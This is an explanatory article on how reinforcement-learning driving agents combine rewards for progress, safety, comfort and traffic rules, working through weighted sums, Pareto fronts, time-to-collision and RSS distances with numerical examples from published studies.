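# Reinforcement learning with several reward terms for autonomous driving, and how the trade-offs between them are set

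## How a driving agent learns from several rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called a reward, that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. In autonomous driving the agent controls a car, usually a simulated one, and the reward has to reflect several aims: arriving without delay, hitting nothing, riding smoothly and obeying traffic law. These aims conflict. For example, a parked car runs almost no risk but makes no progress. How much of one aim the agent gives up for another depends on how its designers measure and combine them. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no industry standard for turning these aims into rewards.

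### One junction, step by step

Junctions without traffic lights are a common test case because drivers have to negotiate who goes first. These junctions lack explicit right-of-way rules, according to *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, Xie and Liu (2026) simulated a simple junction where the agent's car drives straight across while four other cars pass through at constant speed. Every quarter of a second, the agent receives the state, a description of the situation that here consists of twenty numbers giving the position and velocity of all five cars. It then picks an action, one of nine accelerations from −4 to +4 metres per second squared. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network.

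After each action comes a reward. Xie and Liu use

reward = −6 × ((v − 5) / 5)² − 100 × Σ 1 / (d² + 0.01)

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is the distance in metres to another car, and the sum runs over the four other cars. The first term is a charge for departing from the desired speed of 5 metres per second, and the second is a charge for being close to others. Standing still costs 6 per step. So does having one car about four metres away. This is an exchange rate: it fixes how much of one objective the agent will give up for another. A collision, which the simulation registers when d falls below half a metre, costs at least 385 under this formula, as much as 64 steps (16 seconds) at a standstill.

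An episode is one attempt from start to finish. It ends when the car clears the junction or collides, or after 20 seconds. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, here 0.99, for every step into the future. A reward 20 seconds ahead therefore counts for about 45% as much as an immediate one.

The agent's task is to maximise the return, and the next reward alone is a poor guide to that. Suppose a gap opens in the cross traffic. Accelerating into it brings large penalties for a few steps close to other cars, followed by a clear road. Braking brings a small penalty at first and several seconds of delay later. To compare the two, many agents learn a value estimate, or Q-value, which is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state. The Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus 0.99 times the Q-value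 of the best action in the next state.

Some algorithms learn Q-values and then always take the action with the highest one. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely, and often also learn a value estimate to make these adjustments less noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), both of the second kind, have become dominant in recent work on driving, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

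### The reward vector

The junction reward has two parts, called sub-rewards, one for speed and one for distance. The reward vector is the list of sub-rewards at one time step, before they are added up. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the reward is a vector, returns and value estimates are vectors too, with one entry per objective.

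Ordinary training algorithms cannot work with a vector of rewards. Suppose that going now means an expected delay of one second and a collision risk of 1 in 1,000, while waiting means four seconds and 1 in 10,000. An agent that takes the action with the highest value cannot choose between them, because going is better on delay and waiting is better on safety. PPO has a similar problem. It reinforces an action according to how far the return exceeded expectations, and a vector can exceed expectations on one entry while falling short on another. Any two policies can be ranked by a single reward, but Hayes and colleagues point out that a vector gives only a partial ranking, so "the best policy" has no meaning until someone supplies a function that maps the vector to one number, or some other rule for comparing vectors.

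Collapsing the reward vector into a single number can hide differences in safety, as Xie and Liu's results show. They compared four algorithms with a near-optimal reference plan. On average return, a deep Q-network fell 18.4 points short of the reference and fitted value iteration fell 21.0 short. The Q-network therefore scored slightly better, but it crashed in 79 of 20,000 test runs, about four times as many as the 20 for fitted value iteration. Xie and Liu explain that collisions are so rare that averaging over all runs dilutes their effect on the score.

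Hayes and colleagues also argue that keeping rewards separate makes an agent's decisions easier to explain. If a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why, a robot with a single overall value can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With a separate value for each objective, it could report that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the priority.

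### The Pareto front

Suppose policy A crosses the junction in 5 seconds on average and collides once in 1,000 crossings, policy B takes 7 seconds and collides once in 10,000, and policy C takes 8 seconds and collides once in 2,000. B is faster and safer than C, so there is no reason to choose C if only time and collisions matter. A is two seconds faster than B, but B has nine fewer collisions per 10,000 crossings, so neither is better on both objectives. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, which in this example are A and B.

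Real measurements look much the same. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran three policies through 10,000 simulated trials of each manoeuvre. One was a conventional rule that waits until the time-to-collision (TTC) exceeds a threshold. TTC is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if their assumed motion continued. The other two were learned agents, one controlling its speed throughout and the other choosing only when to set off.

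| Policy | Straight across: average time, collisions | Right turn: average time, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | 6.19 s, 0.00% | 6.46 s, 0.00% |
| Learned, controls speed | 4.40 s, 0.14% | 5.47 s, 0.47% |
| Learned, chooses when to go | 4.63 s, 0.01% | 4.63 s, 0.04% |

Going straight across, no policy dominates another, although the rule is safer than the last agent by only one crash in 10,000 trials. On the right turn, the speed-controlling agent is dominated, since the other learned agent is both faster and safer. Time and safety trade off between policies on the front, but a policy behind it can improve on both. An engineer therefore can't infer from the first two rows of the right-turn column alone that saving a second must add about 47 crashes in 10,000 trials.

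### Real conflicts and badly measured ones

Some conflicts between objectives are inherent to driving. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that risk rises as soon as a car starts moving, yet it has to move to reach its destination. Better sensors and training can reduce the risk that comes with each second saved, but changing the reward can't eliminate it.

Other conflicts come from how designers measured an objective. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in the reward of Roach, an earlier driving agent. That reward includes a term for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a stationary car there receives the full speed reward at every step. In the simulator, lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red. Progress and correct speed conflicted here only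 because the speed term rewarded waiting. Jaeger and colleagues propose rewarding the share of the route completed instead, which removes the conflict because the total is capped at 100% and waiting adds nothing to it.

Roach's reward also contains shaping rewards, which encourage behaviour thought to help, such as keeping the right position and orientation on the road. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the experience used for each training update, agents trained on this reward got stuck in a policy of not driving on many routes, which scored well on position and orientation. Their driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 34 to 2 out of 100.

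When two sub-rewards conflict because one measures its goal badly, the remedy is to improve that sub-reward, since tuning the weights only hides the fault. If the goals themselves conflict, the designer has to decide how much risk to accept for each second saved.

### Where the agents train

Driving agents can't learn by trial and error on public roads, so nearly all of this learning happens in simulation. The best-known setting is CARLA, an open simulator of urban streets that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built for developing, training and testing driving systems. As at the junction above, the agent acts, the simulated traffic moves on, and the agent receives a reward at every step. This method needs a lot of experience. Earlier driving agents trained with PPO for 1 to 10 million steps, while Jaeger and colleagues trained theirs for 300 million in CARLA, which took a week on one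 eight-GPU machine.

In much of the work from 2025 and 2026, researchers instead train a planner to imitate recorded human driving and then refine it with reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes known problems with imitation alone. Small errors accumulate until the car has drifted off the road, and two planned paths can be equally close to the human's even though one is smooth and the other requires repeated hard braking.

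The refinement is usually done on *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on recorded driving. The planner receives the sensor data for one moment and outputs a trajectory for the next four seconds. As *BLUE* (2026) explains, the simulation then follows that trajectory without running the planner again, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark gives sub-scores for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision (TTC), progress and comfort. The total score, PDMS, multiplies safety factors by a weighted average of the rest.

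The training method is most often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), borrowed from work on language models. *FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. The planner samples a group of candidate trajectories for one scene, and the simulation gives each a PDMS. Each trajectory's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty keeps the planner near its imitation-trained starting point. If four candidates score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and, because of a collision, 0, the average is 0.65 and the advantages are about +0.66, +0.66, +0.40 and −1.72. If all four score the same, their advantages are zero and the planner learns nothing from that scene.

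GRPO in this form uses one number per trajectory, so the trade-offs between rewards are those already built into PDMS. *EponaX* (2026) adds a trade-off between this score and resemblance to human driving by keeping an imitation term in the training objective at 0.8 times the weight of the reinforcement term.

*ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports the sub-scores before and after such a refinement. The total score, PDMS, rose from 86.8 to 89.6. Staying on the drivable area improved from 95.1 to 97.8 and progress from 81.1 to 83.5, while the collision score fell from 98.3 to 98.2 and comfort from 100 to 99.8. Those losses are tiny and may be noise, but taken at face value, they mean the refined planner does not match or beat the original on every sub-score, which PDMS alone would not show.

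The weakness of NAVSIM's first version is that other vehicles don't respond to the planner's car. Yang and colleagues class it as a test on recordings with simulation-based metrics, because the planner's choices don't affect the situations it faces next. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a second version, which adds vehicles that respond and a follow-up stage that starts from disturbed positions. Some teams have returned to step-by-step training in more realistic surroundings. In *AXE*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used PPO to refine an imitation-trained planner in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders photorealistic camera views. Their reward covers route completion, alignment with the route and safety violations, but neither the reward nor the criteria for selecting a trajectory include comfort. The reward therefore gives comfort no weight against the other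 objectives, and they warn that the car may drive less smoothly than a person would.

### Ways of settling a conflict

Designers have several ways to choose a point on the Pareto front. The most common is to add the sub-rewards, often after multiplying each by a fixed weight, as *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) does with efficiency, risk and safety. A gate switches other sub-rewards off or scales them down. In the reward of Jaeger and colleagues, for example, speeding reduces the reward for progress. A priority order ranks the objectives, so that comfort, for instance, affects only the choice among actions that safety does not rule out. A constraint limits an expected quantity such as collision risk, and the agent maximises everything else within that limit. Designers can also put off the choice by training one policy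 that takes the weights as an input, or infer the weights from how people drive or which drives they prefer.

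## How time, safety, comfort and traffic rules are measured as rewards

Before designers can trade objectives against each other, they have to express each one as a number that a computer can calculate at every step. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues sorted the terms of published reward functions into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. They excluded terms that only help training, such as those that encourage the agent to explore. They separated traffic rules from safety because laws change with the situation.

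None of the four categories has an industry standard for measuring it as a reward. The standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF cover other aspects of safety. ISO 26262 concerns hardware failures and software bugs, and a car with neither can still crash because of a bad driving decision, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The main comfort standard rates the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine, but the result depends on the passenger's age and height, so it is of little use for a car that carries different passengers all day or drives empty. Researchers therefore write their own formulas, and two agents trained with a "safety reward" may be learning quite different things.

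### Time and progress

The simplest measure of progress is a bonus for reaching the destination. An untrained agent may drive for a long time without earning it, so designers usually add a reward that the agent receives at every step.

One way to encourage the agent to save time is to give it a small penalty at each step. *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Li and Chan, 2019) used a penalty of 0.05 times the length of the time step while the car changed lanes or merged. A time penalty applies even when waiting is the right choice, which can make a crash preferable to waiting. Suppose an obstacle permanently blocks the road, the penalty is 1 for each step and 50 for a crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so the agent does better by driving into the obstacle. A crash penalty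 above 100 would prevent this, but with a discount factor of 0.999 it would have to exceed 1,000, because that is the new total for waiting forever.

Some designers try to penalize only needless waiting. *CORAL* (Saleem and Kim, 2026) trained a CARLA agent on routes that grew from 10 to 150 metres during training. In the later stages, the idle penalty starts once the car has spent 1.25 seconds below 0.6 metres per second, and it grows to its maximum over the next four seconds. It does not apply while the car waits at a red light. That exception is enough in their simulation, which contains no other road users. On a real street, a car also waits for pedestrians, buses and oncoming traffic, and the designer would have to list every such case.

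Speed is another common measure. In *Parameterized Decision-making with Multi-modal Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the car's speed divided by the speed limit. A reward based only on speed is just as high when the car drives away from its destination. Other designs penalise departures from a desired speed, usually set from the speed limit without regard to traffic density or weather.

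Distance covered has the same problem with direction, and measuring the straight-line distance to the goal solves it only partly, since roads bend. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues recommends distance along the route instead. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a typical version based on the lane:

progress reward = β × (s now − s one step ago) × (1 if the direction is correct, otherwise 0)

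where s is the car's position along the centre line and β is a constant.

Without a cap, this formula rewards speeding. Saleem and Kim divide the distance gained in each step by 0.35 metres and cap the result at 1, so at 20 steps per second the progress term stops increasing above 7 metres per second. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) caps progress at the distance a car would cover at the local speed limit and sets backward progress to zero. Setting it to zero leaves a small loophole in principle, because a car can roll back a metre without penalty and then be rewarded for covering that metre again. Saleem and Kim avoid this by letting the term go negative.

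### Collisions

Most safety rewards begin with a fixed penalty for a collision. This penalty is easy to understand, but its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. It is also the same for a scrape in a car park as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Xia and colleagues went further and gave the same reward of −20 for hitting a vehicle, leaving the road, departing from the route and breaking a traffic rule.

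To reflect severity, some designers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects. Others use the damage that the simulator computes, which would be very hard to obtain on a real road. A third approach, which the 2024 review reports from earlier work, uses speed:

collision reward = −x × (v² + 0.5)

where v is the agent's speed at impact and x is a constant. A crash at 10 metres per second costs 100.5x and one at 2 metres per second costs 4.5x, about a twentieth as much. This gives the agent a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. The weakness is that v is the agent's own speed. If the agent stops in the middle of a junction and a lorry hits it at 15 metres per second, the penalty is only 0.5x.

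All these penalties stay at zero until a collision. An agent that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres gets the same score as one that leaves two metres, so it learns about danger only from collisions.

Rewarding distance from other cars is an obvious remedy, but this reward is also easy to get wrong. When merging, Wang and colleagues' agent receives −0.01 times the sum of its distances to the cars ahead of and behind its target gap. As printed, this term rewards the car for approaching the gap. Once the car is inside, the two distances add up to nearly the same total wherever it sits, so it receives nearly the same reward in the middle of the gap as right behind the car ahead.

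### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision (TTC) takes speed into account. When one car is behind another, TTC is conventionally the gap between them divided by the difference in speed if the rear car is faster, and infinity otherwise (*Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, 2025). A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a TTC of 4 seconds.

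Rewards usually ignore TTC above some threshold. Xia and colleagues set theirs at 4 seconds and used

safety reward = the larger of −3 and log(TTC / 4)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 at a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds and 1.39 at 1 second, and it reaches its limit of 3 at 0.2 seconds. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues prefer TTC to distance because a low TTC nearly always calls for immediate action, whereas a short distance may be harmless.

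TTC does not reflect the danger of following another car closely at the same speed. If two cars travel at 20 metres per second with 2 metres between them, their TTC is infinite because the gap isn't closing. Headway, the time the rear car needs to reach the front car's current position, does reflect this danger, as it is only about a tenth of a second here. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that regulators in several countries use headway for their recommendations and as a threshold for fines.

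Risk is even harder to measure at junctions, because TTC is infinite whenever the predicted paths don't bring the two cars to the same place at the same time. Two cars that cross the same spot half a second apart may therefore register no risk. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) makes the related criticism that TTC assumes a collision is certain and so can't evaluate near-crashes. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* judges TTC much less valid at intersections than in car-following. It describes measures that suit intersections better, including the smallest distance the two cars will reach and post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one car leaving the shared area and the other entering it. Post-encroachment time can be known for certain only afterwards, so a reward that has to react earlier needs a predicted version.

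### Safe distances under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) checks whether a car could still stop if the car in front suddenly braked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, developed it as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. No car can be sure of avoiding every accident, since one boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it, so the goal of RSS is a car that never causes an accident. The first of its five rules is not to hit anyone from behind.

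The safe following distance assumes the worst case within stated limits. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes, at a gentler rate. The required distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its braking rate and B is the front car's maximum braking rate. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains b as comfortable braking and B as emergency braking.

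Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, built a reward on these distances. They set ρ to 0.3 seconds, a to 6, b to 4 and B to 8 metres per second squared. Suppose both cars are travelling at 6 metres per second:

- During the response time, the rear car covers 6 × 0.3 + ½ × 6 × 0.3² = 2.07 metres and reaches 7.8 metres per second.
- It then needs 7.8² / 8 = 7.61 metres to stop.
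- The front car stops in 6² / 16 = 2.25 metres.
- The safe distance is 2.07 + 7.61 − 2.25 = 7.43 metres.

TTC would report no risk here at any distance, because the speeds are equal.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed response time and acceleration. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the movements of other road users, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. Putting that value into the example raises the safe distance from 7.4 to 19 metres. The agent in the 2025 experiment has a maximum speed of 6 metres per second, so it can't accelerate as the formula assumes. Without that acceleration, 4 metres would be enough.

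Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these numbers involves a trade-off. Their proof that the rear car won't hit the front one holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. A higher B covers more real emergencies but makes the car more defensive, and an infinite B means treating every car ahead as a stationary object, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the values. A designer who adopts RSS therefore trades some time for safety before choosing any reward weights.

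RSS by itself sorts distances into safe and dangerous, while a learning agent benefits from a graded signal. Abouelazm and colleagues convert the distance into a "risk field", a penalty that fades with distance in two dimensions. Considering only the lengthwise direction for two cars heading the same way, it is

risk = 1 / (1 + (g / r)⁴)⁴

where g is the gap between the cars and r is the RSS distance. With r at 7.43 metres, the risk is 0.98 at 2 metres, 0.78 at half the safe distance and 0.06 at the full safe distance. A second field uses fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways, so that the car keeps some room even when everything is moving slowly. The two fields count equally, and only the most dangerous neighbour contributes.

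For crossing traffic, the penalty again depends on time to collision (TTC), assuming that both cars accelerate towards each other. It starts below 7 seconds, is about 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and reaches 1 at 0.7 seconds.

### Comfort

Comfort terms usually penalize acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) or steering. Xia and colleagues divide the change in acceleration between two steps by 6 metres per second squared. Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward averages acceleration, jerk and steering rate after dividing each by its maximum.

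Each of these measures captures only part of what a passenger feels. A car that brakes hard and steadily has high jerk only when the braking starts and ends. Penalising the steering angle penalises the car for following a bend, which is a reason to penalise the rate of steering instead. Wang and colleagues measured only turning motion in lane changes and only forward acceleration in merges, because those were what the agent controlled in each task. Saleem and Kim penalise changes in the steering and pedal commands, and add a penalty for pressing throttle and brake together. This discourages erratic control, although two cars can respond quite differently to the same command.

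A comfort term can also work against safety. Two of the publications in the 2024 review penalise hard braking, which may be necessary in an emergency.

Many designers leave comfort out of the reward. The 2024 review lists nine publications with no comfort term, including the original CARLA paper and Isele and colleagues' work on occluded intersections. The most complete definition of comfort the reviewers found includes right of way, acceleration and jerk, but omits the steering rate. None of the reward functions they examined covered everything in that definition.

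### Traffic rules

Rewards most often cover the rules on staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit, because both are easy to measure. A typical lane term penalises the car's distance from the lane's centre, divided by the lane's width. It applies whatever the reason for the deviation, so it also penalises a car that moves over to give a cyclist more room. Li and colleagues warn that a lane-centring reward combined with safety terms can leave an agent following a slow vehicle indefinitely.

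The penalty for speeding usually grows with how far the agent exceeds the limit, and the 2024 review found no publication that enforced a limit strictly. An agent will therefore speed whenever the reward for saving time outweighs the penalty. The 2025 reward of Abouelazm and colleagues gives a flat −1 for breaking any rule, so slight speeding gets the same penalty as running a red light. The 2024 review also found no mechanism for obeying several laws at once, or for relaxing one when necessary, such as to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry.

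Behaviour at red lights is harder to reward correctly because the car must start braking well before the line. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the first version of the rule term penalised the agent for failing to brake within fixed distances of red lights and pedestrian crossings. A fixed distance can't suit every speed, since a car travelling three times as fast needs about nine times the distance to brake.

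A penalty for breaking a traffic rule doesn't guarantee that the agent learns to follow it. Saleem and Kim's agent loses 8 points for crossing a red light and gains points for stopping correctly and setting off on green. In the final test, it reached its goal in 68% to 99% of runs, depending on the town, but crossed 347 of the 986 red lights it met. Even in the town where it had trained, it crossed 71 of 176.

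The size of the goal bonus may be part of the reason. On the longest routes the bonus is between 1,040 and 1,560 points, and rewards lose 1% of their value every twentieth of a second. An agent five seconds from a 1,040-point bonus therefore loses about 69 points of present value by waiting one second, far more than the penalty of 8. The rewards for stopping correctly and the rescaling of rewards during training would offset some of this. The simulation also had no other traffic, so the collision penalty gave the agent no further reason to stop at a red light.

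Right of way may be the hardest rule to write as a formula. Who should go first depends on what the other driver is doing, and Yang and colleagues note that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a yield is well timed. Xia and colleagues instead measured the agent's effect on the car behind it, using an "impact" term that penalises the agent when that car slows by more than 0.1 metres per second within one 0.1-second step.

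They trained the agent with and without this term. With it, the time during which the car behind had to slow down fell from 6.67 to 5.48 seconds, while the agent's own driving time rose only from 53.33 to 53.61 seconds per kilometre. Its minimum TTC improved from 2.23 to 3.15 seconds. The term is still a poor substitute for right of way, since it ignores crossing traffic and penalises the agent even when the other driver should have yielded.

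### What happened when researchers added a risk term

Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) added these measures in stages to test what they contribute. They trained three agents with deep Q-networks (DQN) in CARLA. Each agent received a camera image, laser measurements and data on its own motion, and chose a target speed and a position within the lane. The agents trained at seven junctions without traffic lights and were tested at three others. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum allowed.

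The first reward covered traffic rules and progress. The second added comfort and driving style, meaning a desired speed and a central lane position. The third added the risk term. Rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding or leaving the road appear to apply in all three.

| Density | Reward | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 2.75 m/s |
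| 0.5 | + style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 3.26 m/s |
| 0.5 | + risk | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 3.47 m/s |
| 0.75 | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% | 2.59 m/s |
| 0.75 | + style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 3.13 m/s |
| 0.75 | + risk | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 2.42 m/s |
| 1.0 | + style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 2.91 m/s |
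| 1.0 | + risk | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 2.78 m/s |

The style and comfort terms nearly eliminated departures from the road, most likely because of the penalty for leaving the lane's centre. They reduced collisions only slightly, and not at all in the densest traffic. The risk term reduced collisions at every traffic density, by an average of 21 percentage points (about 42%) compared with the second reward. In light traffic the agent also drove slightly faster than before, so the extra safety there did not come from slowing down. Even the best agent still crashed in about one run in five.

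With the risk term, however, departures from the road rose from 0.2% to 7.3% at the lowest density and from zero to 12.8% at the highest. Leaving the road ends the run, so some of these runs might otherwise have ended in collisions. The combined rate of collisions and departures still fell, from 35.7% to 26.9% at the lowest density and from 62.7% to 51.6% at the highest.

The agent's more frequent departures from the road are more likely due to the risk penalty than to the penalties at the end of a run. The agent receives the risk penalty at every step near another car, and can reduce it by steering away, sometimes too far. The end-of-run penalties don't explain the increase, because the agent loses 50 points for leaving the road but only about 40 for a collision at 3.5 metres per second, as the collision penalty shrinks at lower speeds. Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase a necessary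 trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task, but they tested only one set of weights, so their results don't establish that it was necessary. A larger penalty for straying from the lane might have kept the car on the road while preserving most of the reduction in collisions.

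## Adding sub-rewards with fixed weights

In Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the weights determined how far the agent would stray from its lane to get away from another car. Most driving rewards settle conflicts in this way, with a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ

where each r is a sub-reward and each w is a fixed weight. The ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their sub-rewards. If a metre of progress earns 2 points and a unit of discomfort costs 6, the agent will accept one more unit of discomfort for anything over three metres. Doubling every weight doubles every return and leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios matter in principle. In training, the overall scale can matter too. For example, SAC adds a bonus for varied behaviour to the reward, and doubling the weights halves the relative size of that bonus.

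In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues list thirteen publications that add the terms without weights and nine that use explicit weights. They object that a plain sum gives safety and progress the same weight. That is true only if both terms have the same scale, but designers usually build the weights into the terms, for instance by setting the reward to −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step.

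The junction reward of Isele and colleagues deducted 10 points for a collision and 0.01 points for each time step. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reports that each step lasted 0.2 seconds and that a successful crossing earned 1 point. A collision therefore scored 11 points less than a successful crossing. Before discounting, that equals the penalty for 220 seconds of delay.

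Going straight across, the agent that chose only when to set off took 0.23 seconds longer than the agent that controlled its speed, but had 13 fewer collisions per 10,000 crossings. It is the better of the two if a collision counts for more than 177 seconds of delay. The conventional TTC rule took another 1.56 seconds and had one fewer collision per 10,000 crossings, so it is better still only if a collision counts for more than 15,600 seconds, or 4.3 hours. This second threshold is very rough because it depends on a single crash. Even so, an engineer who considers a crash much worse than a few hours of delay would choose the rule, while the reward favours the agent that chose only when to set off.

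### A blocked lane

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, trained agents to get through a busy roundabout in CARLA. Their reward is the sum of five terms:

- the car's speed v in metres per second, or 10 − v if v is above 5
- −0.5 times the square of the steering angle
- −10 for a collision
- −1 for being more than 2 metres from the route
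- −0.1 at every step, to discourage standing still

According to Knox and colleagues, the simulation computes this reward every 100 milliseconds. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car stops in front of it, the car loses 0.1 points every 100 milliseconds, or 1 point per second. After ten seconds, it has lost as many points as it would in a crash. An episode can last 50 seconds, and a car that waits for all 50 loses five times as many points as it would in a crash.

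Discounting changes these figures only a little. The agent makes a decision every 400 milliseconds and receives the sum of four rewards, here −0.4. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, the cost of waiting for n decisions is

0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

This passes 10 at the 29th decision, after 11.6 seconds. Waiting for the full 50 seconds costs 28.6, and waiting forever would cost 40.

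The speed term further increases the incentive to crash. At any speed up to 5 metres per second, the car earns 10 points per metre, so one metre of driving exactly offsets the penalty for a collision. An agent stopped two metres from the tree can earn about 20 points by driving at it and lose 10 on impact, so it would gain from crashing even if waiting carried no penalty.

On an open road, the agent avoids collisions because they end the episode. A collision with 60 metres still to drive forfeits nearly 600 points. Suppose a delivery van blocks the road for 20 seconds, with 60 metres of clear road beyond it. Waiting and then driving on at 5 metres per second has a discounted return of about 293, far more than the agent could get by hitting the van. The penalty of 10 determines the agent's choice only when it has little reward left to earn, as at a permanent obstacle or near the end of its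 route.

Chen and colleagues' best agent, trained with SAC, reached its goal in 58% of 50 test runs. Nearly all the failures were collisions with the car in front. Chen and colleagues blame the agent's input, which showed the speed of other cars only indirectly. The low collision penalty may have contributed, although an agent that crashed early in the roundabout stood to lose much more from the episode ending than from the penalty.

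Chen and Tomizuka later used a collision penalty of 200 in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and kept the constant at −0.1. If the timing was the same, waiting forever would still reduce the return by 40, and crashing into the tree from two metres away would no longer be better than waiting.

### Metres against damage in the 2017 CARLA reward

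Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning agent in the original CARLA paper on this weighted sum:

reward = 1000 × distance gained (km) + 0.05 × speed gained (km/h) − 0.00002 × new collision damage − 2 × increase in overlap with the sidewalk − 2 × increase in overlap with the opposite lane

Distance is measured in kilometres, so the weight of 1000, though much larger than the others, gives one point for each metre of progress. Speeding up by 20 km/h also gives one point.

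The exchange rate between metres and damage is harder to work out because the paper gives no unit for damage. Knox and colleagues assume a scale from 0 to 1. CARLA's *Measurements*, a page of the simulator's documentation, instead describes collision intensity as accumulated impulse (the change in momentum) in kg·m/s. That page applies from version 0.8.0, and CARLA's *release 0.8.0* (2018) announced the switch to standard units after the paper had appeared. Unreal Engine, on which CARLA runs, measures length in centimetres, so the older unit may have been kg·cm/s. For a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 10 metres per second and stops dead, the three readings give very different results:

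| Meaning of "damage" | Cost of the crash | Progress that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 1, total damage | 0.00002 points | 0.02 mm |
| Impulse in kg·m/s | 0.3 points | 30 cm |
| Impulse in kg·cm/s | 30 points | 30 m |

Impulse is also a poor measure of harm to people. A 75 kg pedestrian takes up little of the car's momentum, so the penalty for hitting one is about a twentieth of the penalty for hitting the wall at the same speed. This penalty equals 1.4 metres of progress on the last reading and 1.4 centimetres on the second. In three of four test conditions, the agent drove further between collisions with pedestrians than the two systems that did not use reinforcement learning. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a large negative reward for such collisions could explain this, but the printed formula doesn't provide one on any of these readings.

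As in the roundabout, ending the episode may matter more than the penalty for damage. Knox and colleagues list a collision as one of the events that end an episode under this reward. If they are right, a car that crashes with 500 metres to go loses the 500 points it could still have earned, and the weight on damage hardly matters.

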